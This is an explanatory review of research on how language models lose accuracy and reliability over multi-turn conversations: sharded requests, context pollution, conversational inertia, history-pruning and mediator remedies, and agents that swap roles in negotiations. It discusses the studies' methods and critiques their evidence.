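Because each model handled each request ten times, the researchers could also measure how much its scores varied. Let $S_1, \ldots, S_N$ be the scores from $N$ runs of one request. They defined three measures:

$$\bar{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

$\bar{P}$ is average performance. $A$ is aptitude, how well the model does on a good run, and $U$ is unreliability, the gap between good and bad runs.

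Suppose a model writes a caption for the same table ten times and scores 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 90. Its average performance is 58. Its aptitude is the 90th percentile score, which is 90. Its unreliability is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentile scores, which is 90 minus 20, or 70.

When requests were sharded instead of given in full, aptitude fell by an average of 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. On a typical sharded request, a model's good runs scored about 50 points higher than its bad ones. The researchers concluded that models in long exchanges lose only a little ability but become much less reliable.

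The measures exaggerate this contrast on the four tasks where an answer scores either 0 or 100. If a model solves a request in eight runs out of ten, its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. If it solves the request in only two runs out of ten, both numbers are still 100, although its average has fallen from 80 to 20. A model can therefore become much worse at a task without losing any aptitude, but the drop in its average performance still reflects the decline.

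### From an early guess to a wrong answer

One failed conversation was a maths problem, split into six shards, about the total calories in some pastries. The right answer was 85,000. After the opening message, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, described four pastries unrelated to the problem. By the fourth turn, it interpreted the user's new details correctly but also updated the figures for its own pastries. Its working grew increasingly complicated, and it lost track of the original question. Its final answer covered only the mini blueberry muffins, which were half of the calculation.

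Laban and colleagues identify four habits behind such failures:

- Models answer too early. On the programming and maths tasks, conversations with a first complete answer in the first fifth of the turns scored 31 on average, compared with 64 when it came in the last fifth.
- They hold on to earlier answers. Successive answers grew longer, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the full request. Even correct Python functions were 27% longer.
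- They neglect the middle of the conversation. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, but only 8% were to documents from the second or from the third turn.
- They write too much. On five of the six tasks, conversations with the longest replies scored lower than those with the shortest. The researchers suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user said.

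These are correlations, and a hard request could lead to both long replies and wrong answers. The figures on early answers could also be skewed, because a correct answer ends the conversation. If the researchers measured progress against the conversation's actual length, every correct first answer would fall in the last fifth, which alone would raise the later scores. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) still supports the general point, since its models detected that information was missing but stopped asking questions before they had enough.

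### Repeating the request

The researchers reminded the model what the user had said with either a recap, where the user repeats everything in one extra message at the end, or a snowball, where the user repeats all earlier details in every turn. The table gives averages over the four right-or-wrong tasks.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | 84.4 | 90.9 |
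| Sharded | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Sharded, with snowball | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Sharded, with recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The recap recovered about half of the loss, but it is hard to use in practice because it requires knowing which turn will be the last. The snowball avoids this problem but recovered only 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse after a conversation of several turns, even when the current message contained everything they needed. The last message of a recap contains the same information as the concatenated request, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the recap than with the concatenated request, and GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower. The wording differed slightly because the recap repeated the simulated user's phrasing, but the main difference was the earlier conversation.

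Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token, didn't help much either. Going from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 18 to 3 on full requests, but only from 41 to 32 on sharded ones with the simulated user's temperature left at 1. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability on those sharded requests stayed at about 50. Even at temperature 0, small differences in the computation can change a token, and a change in an early turn affects everything after it.

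Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the chatbot to collect everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation. They also call on developers to make models more reliable over several turns. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) have since tried this in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* by rewarding models for correct answers and for holding back when they can't yet answer.

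### Results with newer models

The 2025 experiment used models that are now old. The committee that gave the paper an award at ICLR, a machine learning conference, discussed this concern and still considered the paper's conclusions relevant to the best models (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*).

In September 2026, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* repeated the comparison with five models and the same six tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between scores on full and sharded requests was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok scored highest on full requests but did not have the smallest gap. Database queries and software commands again had large drops in score, while summaries changed least.

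The problem has therefore lasted, but the two studies can't show how much it has shrunk. Both tested GPT-4o, whose average gap was about 28 points out of 100 in the published 2025 scores and 19 in 2026. The later study used temperature 0 and scored only the final answer, so the set-up can change the gap as much as the choice of model does.

### The argument from ambiguity

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, published in February 2026, agrees that scores fall but explains the drop differently. It argues that an early guess is a sensible response to an incomplete request, because training rewards models for being helpful. If the guess is wrong and the simulated user gives the next detail without objecting, the model takes this as approval. On this view, the model can do the task but has misunderstood what the user wants.

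The paper's theoretical argument starts by splitting the model's work into two parts. Let $C$ be the conversation so far, $I$ a possible intention of the user, and $R$ a reply. Then

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I) \times P(I \mid C)$$

$P(I \mid C)$ is the probability that the model assigns to an intention $I$ given the conversation $C$, and $P(R \mid I)$ is the probability of the reply $R$ given that intention. The formula assumes that the conversation affects the reply only through the intention.

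The paper argues that people leave things out, so the same words can express many intentions, and the conversation doesn't contain enough information to choose between them. The model falls back on what an average user would want. A larger model learns more about the average user but still can't recover a detail that this user never gave. The paper concludes that scale alone can't solve the problem, citing as evidence that performance fell about equally for weak and strong models in the 2025 study.

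If a conversation leaves two possible user intentions, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a model that has to answer at once will be right at most 60% of the time, however large it is. This limit no longer applies if the model first asks a question and gets a useful reply.

But the argument doesn't explain the results of the sharded test. By the last turn, the user has revealed every shard, so no necessary detail is missing. Models can usually work out the intention from the same shards, since they kept about 95% of their full scores in the concatenated condition. The paper itself accepts in its discussion of memory that the model usually has the facts.

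The formula's assumption also rules out Laban and colleagues' preferred explanation, that the model's earlier answers interfere with its work. The recap results count against that assumption, because the models still did worse after the user restated the whole request. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with changing requests also count against it, because telling a model exactly what the user wanted did not fully restore its score.

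The paper also misreads the evidence on scale. It describes a constant loss of about 60%, but models kept roughly 60% of their score, with a range of 51% to 66%. A similar loss across models doesn't point to ambiguity in particular, because it could come from any weakness they share, such as training mostly on single exchanges.

A model can misread a detail the user has given, for instance by treating the next part of the request as approval of a wrong guess. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who says "Not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that searches for flights before 6 p.m. No information is missing, but every later suggestion will be wrong until the assistant corrects the misreading.

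After the user rejects a suggestion, their method looks for what the assistant misread. It gives each remaining candidate a probability and scores each of the assistant's earlier readings by the total probability of the candidates it excludes. Suppose three flights remain, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If "before 6 p.m." excludes the first two, it scores 0.8. If "direct flights only" excludes just the third, it scores 0.2. The assistant should therefore suspect the departure time first. Depending on a reading's score, the assistant keeps it, checks it with the user or drops it.

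In conversations where mistakes arose naturally, this method took 46% to 79% fewer extra turns to reach the right answer than the best alternative tested. However, it needs a list of possible answers, and the experiments assumed that the user's confirmations were reliable.

### A mediator between user and assistant

As a remedy, *Intent Mismatch* also proposes placing another language model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. For five requests per task, the researchers paired a sharded conversation in which the model had failed with the complete message on which it had succeeded. A language model compared the pairs and wrote general rules for interpreting the user. The mediator uses these rules to rewrite a new conversation as one complete request in the user's voice, which the assistant then answers.

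The table gives average scores on the four right-or-wrong tasks. (The paper prints 92.7 for GPT-5.2 on full requests, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

| Model | Full | Sharded | Sharded, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered more than half of the loss for each model. The largest gains, of about 40 points or more, were on commands for other software. GPT-4o-mini scored only 54.7 with a plain summary of the conversation, and 56.5 with a memory system that stored facts about the user. The researchers take this as evidence that the model needs to understand the user's intention, not just remember the facts.

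However, the mediator both clarifies the request and gives the assistant a fresh start without its earlier answers. One rule in the paper's example is that the mediator should ignore what the assistant said. This process is close to the 2025 advice to collect the details and start a new conversation, so either change could explain the gains.

Joining the user's messages and sending them to the assistant without the mediator would have been a useful control, but the paper doesn't report one. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 on the same four tasks when it received the shards this way, higher than its score with the mediator. The two experiments differed in other respects, and the simulated user's messages are less tidy than the original shards. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the benefit may come from putting everything in one clean message.

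### Scripted users and real ones

According to the theory, a mediator should learn each person's habits of expression. The experiment couldn't test this because all of its conversations came from the same kind of simulated user. The paper acknowledges that users in current tests behave too much alike.

Its criticism of the simulated user is fair, though. A real person who asks about pastries and gets four invented ones would probably point that out. Users in Shaikh and colleagues' chat logs often corrected misunderstandings or reworded their requests. The simulated user can only supply the next detail, so the assistant gets less help than it would from an attentive person.

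Real users are harder to serve in other ways. The simulated user eventually reveals everything, but Laban and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had to reproduce a complete request in a chat included all of it only 34% of the time. The test also ends as soon as an answer is right, whereas a real user may fail to recognise the right answer and keep going. For such reasons, the researchers believe their results underestimate the problem in real conversations. That doesn't follow, because a real user's corrections would reduce the problem.

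The test also covers only requests that depend on details from several turns, whereas many later messages in Huang and colleagues' logs stood alone, so it can't measure how often chatbots fail in everyday use. The conference version describes the simulation as a way to study the behaviour of models, not of users. User models trained on real messages might behave more naturally, but resolving the dispute over the cause requires a simpler experiment. Researchers could run the same sharded conversations with a user who objects to wrong assumptions and with one who doesn't. If the user's silence is the main cause, most of the gap should disappear when the user objects.

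## How earlier answers carry over into later ones

UMAP and t-SNE both draw a map of complex data on which similar items lie close together, so each needs a rule for how different two items are. In the UMAP conversation that Huang and colleagues found in their logs, GPT-5.2 set UMAP to use the Jaccard distance, which suits data made up of yes-or-no labels. It then copied that setting into the t-SNE code, although the team says the standard t-SNE solver can't use it.

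The user's request for t-SNE didn't mention a distance, so the model took the setting from its own earlier answer. The new answer then became part of the history too, where it could lead the model to repeat the mistake. Huang and colleagues call this context pollution, meaning that errors, assumptions or style from a model's earlier answers spread into later ones.

Laban and colleagues suspected that something similar lowers scores when a request arrives in pieces, but much of their evidence was correlational. Later studies have changed the earlier answers while keeping the user's messages the same.

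### Mistakes that travel

To estimate how common context pollution is, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 729 replies in 150 WildChat conversations. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then looked for harm from earlier answers. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%), which came from 39% of the conversations. Most belonged to three groups:

- Intent override (39 replies): the model keeps to the content or form of an earlier answer although the user now wants something else.
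- Code carryover (30 replies): the model reuses code that is wrong or no longer fits.
- Factual carryover (27 replies): the model repeats a false claim from an earlier answer.

Such errors can survive a correction. In a conversation about Android charts, the user showed GPT-5.2 the correct code. The model answered "You're right" and changed the function names, but still loaded packages whose names it had made up. In another conversation, GPT-4 tried to fix a program that should have kept ten candidate solutions. Its successive versions kept two, then eight, then two again. The user gave up and asked for a summary to paste into a new conversation.

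In one of the team's maths examples, an early assumption led to a wrong final answer. John has an 80-foot tree, turns 80% of it into 4-foot logs, cuts each log into 5 planks and sells each plank for 1.20 dollars, so the correct total is 96 dollars. The user revealed these facts one at a time. Given only the height, Qwen3-4B assumed that the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. It built on that figure in every later turn and arrived at 97.80 dollars.

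The error came from the arithmetic, although the team blames the invented width. The width cancels out when one divides the usable wood by the wood in one log, so any width should give 16 logs. The chatbot miscalculated the cylinder's volume, which is about 43.6 cubic feet, and the mistake carried over into its later answers.

A long history might also cause errors just by being long. Huang and colleagues tested this on the 96 flagged replies in the three large groups by replacing all the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length, either Wikipedia passages or random Python code. GPT-5.2 then replied again, in one case apologising for its earlier "unrelated garbage text", and the judge found no pollution in any of the new replies.

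This result suggests that length isn't the cause, but the test was almost certain to produce it. The judge was looking for harmful material carried over from earlier answers, and a random passage contains little that would fit the new reply. The new replies may also have had other faults that the judge wasn't looking for.

### True on average

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) states the general claim as an inequality. Let $U$ be the user's turns so far and $A$ the assistant's earlier turns. Then, on average over many conversations,

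$$p(\text{correct} \mid U, A) < p(\text{correct} \mid U)$$

A model is less likely to answer correctly when its input includes its own earlier answers than when the input contains only the user's messages.

This inequality between averages can hold even when some individual cases go the other way. Suppose a wrong early guess lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.8 to 0.4 in one conversation, and a sound draft raises it from 0.6 to 0.8 in another. The average probability is 0.6 with the earlier answers and 0.7 without them, so the inequality holds, but deleting the draft would still make a correct answer less likely in the second conversation.

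The inequality also depends on what users ask. The paper calls a turn self-contained if the user's messages contain everything the model needs, and referential if the right reply depends on something only the assistant wrote. "Make the second paragraph shorter" is referential because the model needs to see the paragraph it wrote earlier to shorten it.

### Replacing every answer with "Acknowledged"

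*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* tested the claim on finished conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a request piece by piece. The researchers replaced every answer before the last one with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the same model write the final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041).

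The same models scored an average of 0.186 lower when requests arrived in pieces than when they arrived whole, and removing the earlier answers recovered only about a seventh of that loss. But this edit removes helpful answers along with harmful ones, and the average combines large gains and losses. Scores rose by 0.223 on commands for other software and fell by 0.133 on Python functions. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149, while the other four models gained about 0.07 on average. Models may benefit from seeing a half-finished function, though the study doesn't establish why coding scores fell or why DeepSeek reacted so differently.

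"Acknowledged" is also much shorter than most answers, so the gain could have come from a shorter history. To test this, the researchers also tried repeating the word until it matched the original answer's length on 264 of the conversations. The short filler raised the score by 0.069 and the long filler by 0.068, so a shorter history doesn't explain the improvement. (Both gains exceed 0.027 because this is a different set of conversations.)

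On the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the edit changed many results.

| Original answer | Conversations | Changed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 595 | 303 became right (50.9%) |
| Right | 1,329 | 195 became wrong (14.7%) |

The first percentage is far higher than the second, but it applies to fewer conversations. The net gain is 108 correct answers, which raises accuracy from 69% to 75%. At these rates, the edit helps only if the model originally fails in more than about 22% of conversations. Below that, it spoils more answers than it fixes, so a model that usually succeeds could become less accurate if all its earlier answers were removed.

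The edit probably didn't cause all of these changes. A model can answer differently when it is run again, even at temperature 0, and the main results include no control in which the model answered again with its history intact. These random changes shouldn't bias the average score across all conversations, but they inflate the counts of both rescued and harmed answers.

### One answer at a time

To find out which answers matter, the same researchers used a method they call Turn Surgery. They replaced one earlier answer with "Acknowledged", kept everything before it, and replayed the user's remaining messages while the model wrote a new answer to each. They did this for every answer except the last in 237 conversations, selected from those where splitting up the request had clearly lowered the score. This gave 1,440 edited versions, about six per conversation.

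In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one edit raised the final score. In the average conversation, 31.5% of the edits raised it, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it. The position of the edited answer did little to predict an edit's effect. Earlier answers mattered slightly more, and distance from the final message made almost no difference, so a simple rule such as "delete the oldest answers" wouldn't identify the harmful ones.

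The 63.7% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. On tasks scored as right or wrong, an edit turned failure into success in 76 of 157 conversations (48.4%). The published totals imply that the rest of the figure comes from 75 of the 80 conversations about captions and summaries, where almost any rise in the score counted. With about six attempts per conversation, chance alone would produce a rise in most of them.

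Chance could also explain some of the successes on right-or-wrong tasks. If a new attempt with no edit turned a failure into a success 10% of the time, six independent attempts would produce at least one success about 47% of the time ($1 - 0.9^6$). The true rate is unknown, so some edits may well have worked. The researchers took the strongest edit from each of 60 conversations and tested it two more times, and 43 of these 60 edits had the same type of effect all three times. The selection of conversations also affects the average gain of 0.148 per edit, because every conversation selected from the right-or-wrong tasks had already scored 0, so an edit couldn't lower its score.

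The researchers acknowledge that replaying fixed messages also can't show how a different answer would have changed what the user wrote next. Suppose the assistant asks the technician "Metallic mercury or a mercury salt?" and the technician replies "The metal." If "Acknowledged" replaces the question, the technician's reply answers a question the assistant never asked.

### Why a model follows its earlier answers

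One proposed explanation involves attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens as it computes the next one. Each earlier token gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that agents put a disproportionate share of this weight on the corresponding parts of their earlier replies. For instance, when writing the tenth token of a reply, the model attends strongly to tokens near the tenth position in its previous replies. This pattern appears as diagonal lines in a chart of the weights. The team calls the resulting tendency to imitate earlier replies conversational inertia.

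They measured it in the model's final layer. If $w_{i,k,j}$ is the weight that token $i$ of the new reply gives to token $j$ of earlier reply $k$, and the new reply has $n$ tokens, the measure is roughly

$$D = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k} \sum_{|j-i| \le 5} w_{i,k,j}$$

A high $D$ means the model attends a lot to matching positions in its earlier replies. As the history grew, attention to earlier replies rose steadily, while attention to the user's input stayed about the same.

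This habit can be useful. The technician's assistant should write "Entry 3: mercury" in the same form as "Entry 1: acetone", and it can find that form at the matching position in the earlier entry. The habit becomes a problem when the agent also repeats a bad decision, such as a turn in a maze that has already led to a dead end. The diagonal attention pattern alone doesn't prove that attention causes the repetition, because replies with the same layout would produce diagonals anyway.

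The training remedy, Context Preference Learning, has the model propose two actions at the same point in a task, one after seeing its full history and another after seeing only the recent part. Training then makes the second kind of action more likely. This requires no correct answers because the method assumes that the action from the shorter history is usually less imitative and better. That assumption would fail when the agent needs a fact from the older part of the history.

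Wan and colleagues also tried shortening the history while the agent worked. One method kept only the last six rounds. Another let the history grow to twelve rounds, cut it back to one and let it grow again. A third did the same but added a summary of what it had cut. The table gives average scores on eight tasks, including mazes, online shopping and word games.

| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Periodic cut | Cut with summary |
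|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 59.0 | 67.4 | 72.5 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 47.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

Cutting the history helped every model, and the summaries added little or nothing. The training reduced attention to matching positions by more than 10% and raised Qwen's scores, but hardly affected Llama's. In a separate test that required searching the web for facts, the agent scored 25.0 with its history cut to nothing and 29.3 with six rounds kept, so an agent that collects information evidently needs to keep more of its history.

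### Carrying over right and wrong answers alike

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a related explanation based on reasoning rather than attention. In their opening example, a user changes the budget for an urgent trip. The model sticks to its earlier plan of hailing a ride and suggests spending time finding a carpool, even though the trip is urgent. The team calls this contextual inertia and argues that a model holds on to its earlier reasoning whether or not that reasoning was good.

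Researchers measured this carry-over by having GPT-4o rate the similarity between a model's final answer and the answer before it as weak, moderate or strong. Most of the ratings were strong, and they were almost the same whether the conversation ended in a correct answer or a wrong one.

This evidence is indirect. The groups differ in whether the final answer was right, which is an imperfect guide to the quality of the answer before it. Two answers to the same maths problem will also share many steps even if the model works out both from scratch, so strong similarity doesn't prove copying.

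GPT-4o also sorted wrong final answers by cause, attributing between 70% and 90% of the errors to earlier answers and the rest to the final turn. The team used only problems that the tested model usually solved when it had all the information in one message. Even a correct earlier answer can mislead the model. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.2 correctly calculated from the facts given so far that a party had started with 4 gallons of tea. When the user mentioned a second group of drinkers, the model left the first group out of the new total and answered 10.5 gallons instead of 12.

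A judge that reads a transcript can identify where an error first appears, but not whether the model would have succeeded without it. Replacing the earlier answers with "Acknowledged" comes closer to testing that, and it corrected only about half of the failures, some of them probably by chance. The studies used different models and tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but 70% to 90% is probably too high an estimate of the share of errors that removing old answers could prevent.

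*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* also looked for an internal cause in one model, Qwen3-14B. In matched comparisons, edits that improved the final answer changed the model's later activations more than edits that had no effect. But the model's total attention to an answer didn't predict whether replacing that answer would help, which suggests that attention alone is a poor guide to which answers to remove. This doesn't refute conversational inertia, because the study didn't measure attention to matching positions.

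### Training with the complete request as a guide

Chen and colleagues' remedy relies on the fact that models do better when they receive everything at once. They collected conversations in which a model failed more often than it did with the same information in one message. The model then wrote several final answers to each conversation, and reinforcement learning favoured those with the highest reward:

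$$R = R_v + \frac{1}{G} R_s$$

$R_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. $R_s$ measures how natural the answer would be if the model had seen the complete request $x$ in one message. For an answer with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_n$,

$$R_s = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})\right)^{1/n}$$

where $p$ comes from the original model. If an answer had just two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, $R_s$ would be the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. An answer that continues an outdated plan should score low, because nothing in the complete request makes that plan likely.

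The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, on maths and coding requests that arrived in pieces and on maths problems whose details the user corrected. In the middle column, the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

| Model | Before training | Correctness only | With the complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.439 | 0.520 | 0.572 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.540 | 0.659 | 0.676 |
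| Qwen3-4B | 0.652 | 0.731 | 0.784 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.398 | 0.473 | 0.498 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on these conversations accounts for 60% to 88% of the improvement, and the extra reward accounts for the rest. All the training problems were in maths, so the gains in coding show that the skill transfers. After training, the final answer still resembled the previous one in conversations that had gone well, but less so in those that had gone badly. The models are small, though, and the remedy can't help with problems that a model fails to solve even when it has all the information.

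### Cutting the history in real chats

Developers can also change the model's input instead of the model itself. Huang and colleagues compared the full history with four shorter versions in 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 rounds each. GPT-5 judged which reply was better and which stayed closer to the topic. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with a shorter history as with the full one. The standard for "about as well" was generous, since it allowed gaps of up to 10 percentage points between the confidence intervals.

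| What the model received besides the current message | On topic | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and one-sentence summaries of the answers | 4 | 3 |
| The last exchange | 4 | 3 |
| User messages only | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Summaries worked best, often better than the full history, and made the new replies about 25% shorter. In one example, a user first asked for a function that divides a table of texts into segments, and later for a simple test function. The model wrote the test function when given summaries, but with the full history it largely rewrote the first function and never produced the test.

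The results for user-only history, which leaves out the earlier answers, depend on who wrote those answers. The main experiment used the answers from the logs, which mostly came from a different model than the one being tested. When the team repeated the experiment with each model's own answers in the history, two of the four models gave better replies without those answers, but GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still gave better replies with the full history.

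The mix of messages helps explain why so little history is often enough. Of later user turns, 36.4% are self-contained. Another 30.5% give concrete feedback, such as "Use Python instead of Java", which a model can often follow by redoing the task from the user's messages alone. The remaining 33.1% refer back without saying what to change. For example, a model can't act on "The second one is wrong" without the list it refers to, but the only earlier answer it needs is the one containing that list.

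These comparisons rely on GPT-5's judgments of quality. One author checked 80 of them and agreed with 74. But in one published example, a user wrote "Reflect on your response", and GPT-5 gave 7 out of 10 to a reply from a model that couldn't see the earlier response, and 3 to a reply from one that could. The first reply scored higher because it at least attempted a reflection, whereas the second repeated the tutorial from the earlier response.

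Since some messages need the old answers and others don't, the team trained a filter to decide at each turn. It estimates the probability $P$ that GPT-5 would prefer the reply with full history, then subtracts a penalty for length:

$$S = P - \lambda \, \frac{l}{\bar{l}}$$

Here $l$ is the length of the assistant's earlier answers, $\bar{l}$ is the average length across the data, and $\lambda$ sets how much length matters. The model receives its old answers only if $S$ reaches a chosen threshold. At one setting, the model kept over 99% of its full-history performance while using 87% of the tokens.

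That is a modest saving, and the filter is not good at predicting GPT-5's preference, which is its main job. It scored only 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. None of the features it used, including whether a message was a new request, was a significant predictor alone. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to tell in advance which old answers a model will need.

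### Rebuilding the history from the user's messages

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* describes AC3, a method in which a separate call to a language model edits the history before the assistant replies. The model first describes what the user wants, using only the user's messages, then checks the assistant's earlier work against that description. If it finds a problem, it can replace the conversation with the description and a note of what the assistant got right. AC3 resembles the mediator from *Intent Mismatch* but also checks the assistant's earlier answers.

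The table compares this replacement with the full history and with a history that has no assistant messages. The first test uses difficult requests that arrive in pieces, and the second uses telephone support calls in which the assistant runs diagnostic tools. (In the support calls, AC3 could replace the history at most three times.)

| Test and model | Full history | No assistant messages | AC3 |
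|---|---|---|---|
| In pieces, GPT-5.4 | 60.4 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| In pieces, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.3 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| In pieces, Kimi-K2.6 | 60.4 | 68.2 | 74.3 |
| Support calls, GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 0 | 57.9 |
| Support calls, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.2 | 0 | 57.9 |
| Support calls, Kimi-K2.6 | 78.9 | 0 | 71.9 |

The researchers chose the requests given in pieces because they were difficult, which can exaggerate gains. But on all 107 database requests, GPT-5.4-mini scored 56.1% with its full history, 69.2% without its old answers and 75.7% with AC3. On maths, some of the gain may come from the editing model solving the problem itself. That model's notes contained the answer in 47% of cases, and there was no gain in the others.

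The assistant's mistakes can also mislead a separate editor. When the researchers let the editor read the assistant's answers while it worked out what the user wanted, accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on maths and from 53% to 11% on coding. Telling it to rely only on the user's statements didn't solve the problem. These are single runs on about 20 problems each, but the drops are large. They suggest that an answer can mislead a model even if the model didn't write it and doesn't see it under its own role label.

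This may be why summaries failed in the same study. A model that summarised the database conversations faithfully scored 53.3%, slightly below the score with the full history. When its instruction to look for errors was removed, it flagged none in 340 summaries. Summaries helped in Huang and colleagues' chat logs because they cut long-winded text, but a faithful summary of a conversation built on a wrong assumption keeps that assumption.

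AC3 doesn't pick out the harmful passages either. When the researchers removed 111 passages from old answers one at a time, they found that most made little difference and a minority were harmful. Yet AC3 kept only 5 of the 66 passages they could trace, and none of the useful ones. Its gains come from restating the user's request, so it works best when the user's messages already contain all the necessary information.

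Real chats often lack that property, and the evidence from them is mixed. GPT-5-mini judged AC3's replies better than those written with the full history in 83.5% of comparisons, and better than those written without assistant messages in 83.0%. But three other judges, on the same material, favored the replies written without assistant messages over AC3's.

In the support calls, removing the assistant's turns also removed the results of the diagnostic tools, which appeared nowhere else. The model then repeated the same checks until it reached the step limit, and it never solved a case. AC3 avoided this by keeping notes on earlier results, but it still scored 7 to 12 points below the full history, a gap that could be due to chance with so few tasks. It also needs two or three extra model calls per turn. A fairer test would remove only the assistant's explanations, which may contain wrong guesses,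 and keep the tool results, which record what happened on the customer's phone.

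## Chatbots placed in the seeker's role

Developers train chatbots to provide information and help, but also use them in the seeker's role. A travel company might use one agent to book a room from a hotel's agent, and researchers have models play users, patients and students. The model then has to ask questions and turn down offers instead of helping, and it often takes on its partner's role.

The software labels an agent's own messages "assistant" and its partner's messages "user", regardless of which one is the customer. A customer agent therefore writes under the label its training tied to helping, and the hotel's messages carry the label of the person the agent normally serves.

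### Earlier cases

Dialogue models confused themselves with their partners before ChatGPT existed. In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) studied BlenderBot, a Facebook model they had trained further on conversations from a fantasy role-playing game. In one conversation the model, playing a kitchen helper, asked a hunter for meat. When the hunter named a price, the model answered, "I'm just a poor hunter trying to make a living." Human reviewers found a mistaken identity in about 6.5% of the model's messages and 35% of its conversations.

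A short memory can't be the main cause of these mistakes. This version of BlenderBot could read only the last 128 tokens, so it might have lost the description of its character. But a version that could read the whole conversation and the character descriptions did slightly worse, making mistakes in 7.4% of messages and 38% of conversations.

*Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) examined a collection of conversations between pairs of language-model agents. In one, an agent playing an accountant gives instructions to an agent playing an actor who is helping with the books. By the ninth message the accountant is promising to enter the expenses itself, and the actor answers, "Next request, please." Conversations with such role flips averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 for the whole collection. Some of this difference is expected, because a longer conversation gives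 the agents more chances to flip. Flips were rare in the first six messages.

### Two agents and a hotel room

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) ran the largest study of the problem, *Echoing*, in which two agents with opposing roles talked to each other. They say an agent is "echoing" when it abandons its assigned role and adopts its partner's.

Each agent had its own instructions, tools and scoring rule, and could see only the other's messages. In the hotel setting, for example, the customer had a maximum price and a list of wanted extras, while the hotel agent earned points for profit. The agents also negotiated over cars and industrial supplies, and in a fourth setting they played a doctor and a patient. The team paired 22 versions of the customer or patient with three versions of the other party, for 66 pairings, and ran more than 2,500 conversations, or roughly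 ten per pairing in each setting. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether either agent had spoken as the other in each completed conversation.

Echoing occurred in about 5% to 70% of the sales conversations, depending on the model. The table shows some of the results, with a range where rates differed between the three sales settings.

| Model in the seeker's role | Sales | Medical consultation |
|---|---|---|
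| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% | 15–18% (both Gemini 2.5 models) |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average | 0% |

The paper suggests that a doctor's clear authority helps keep the roles apart. That may be true for most of these models, but the smaller Llama model echoed far more often as a patient than as a customer.

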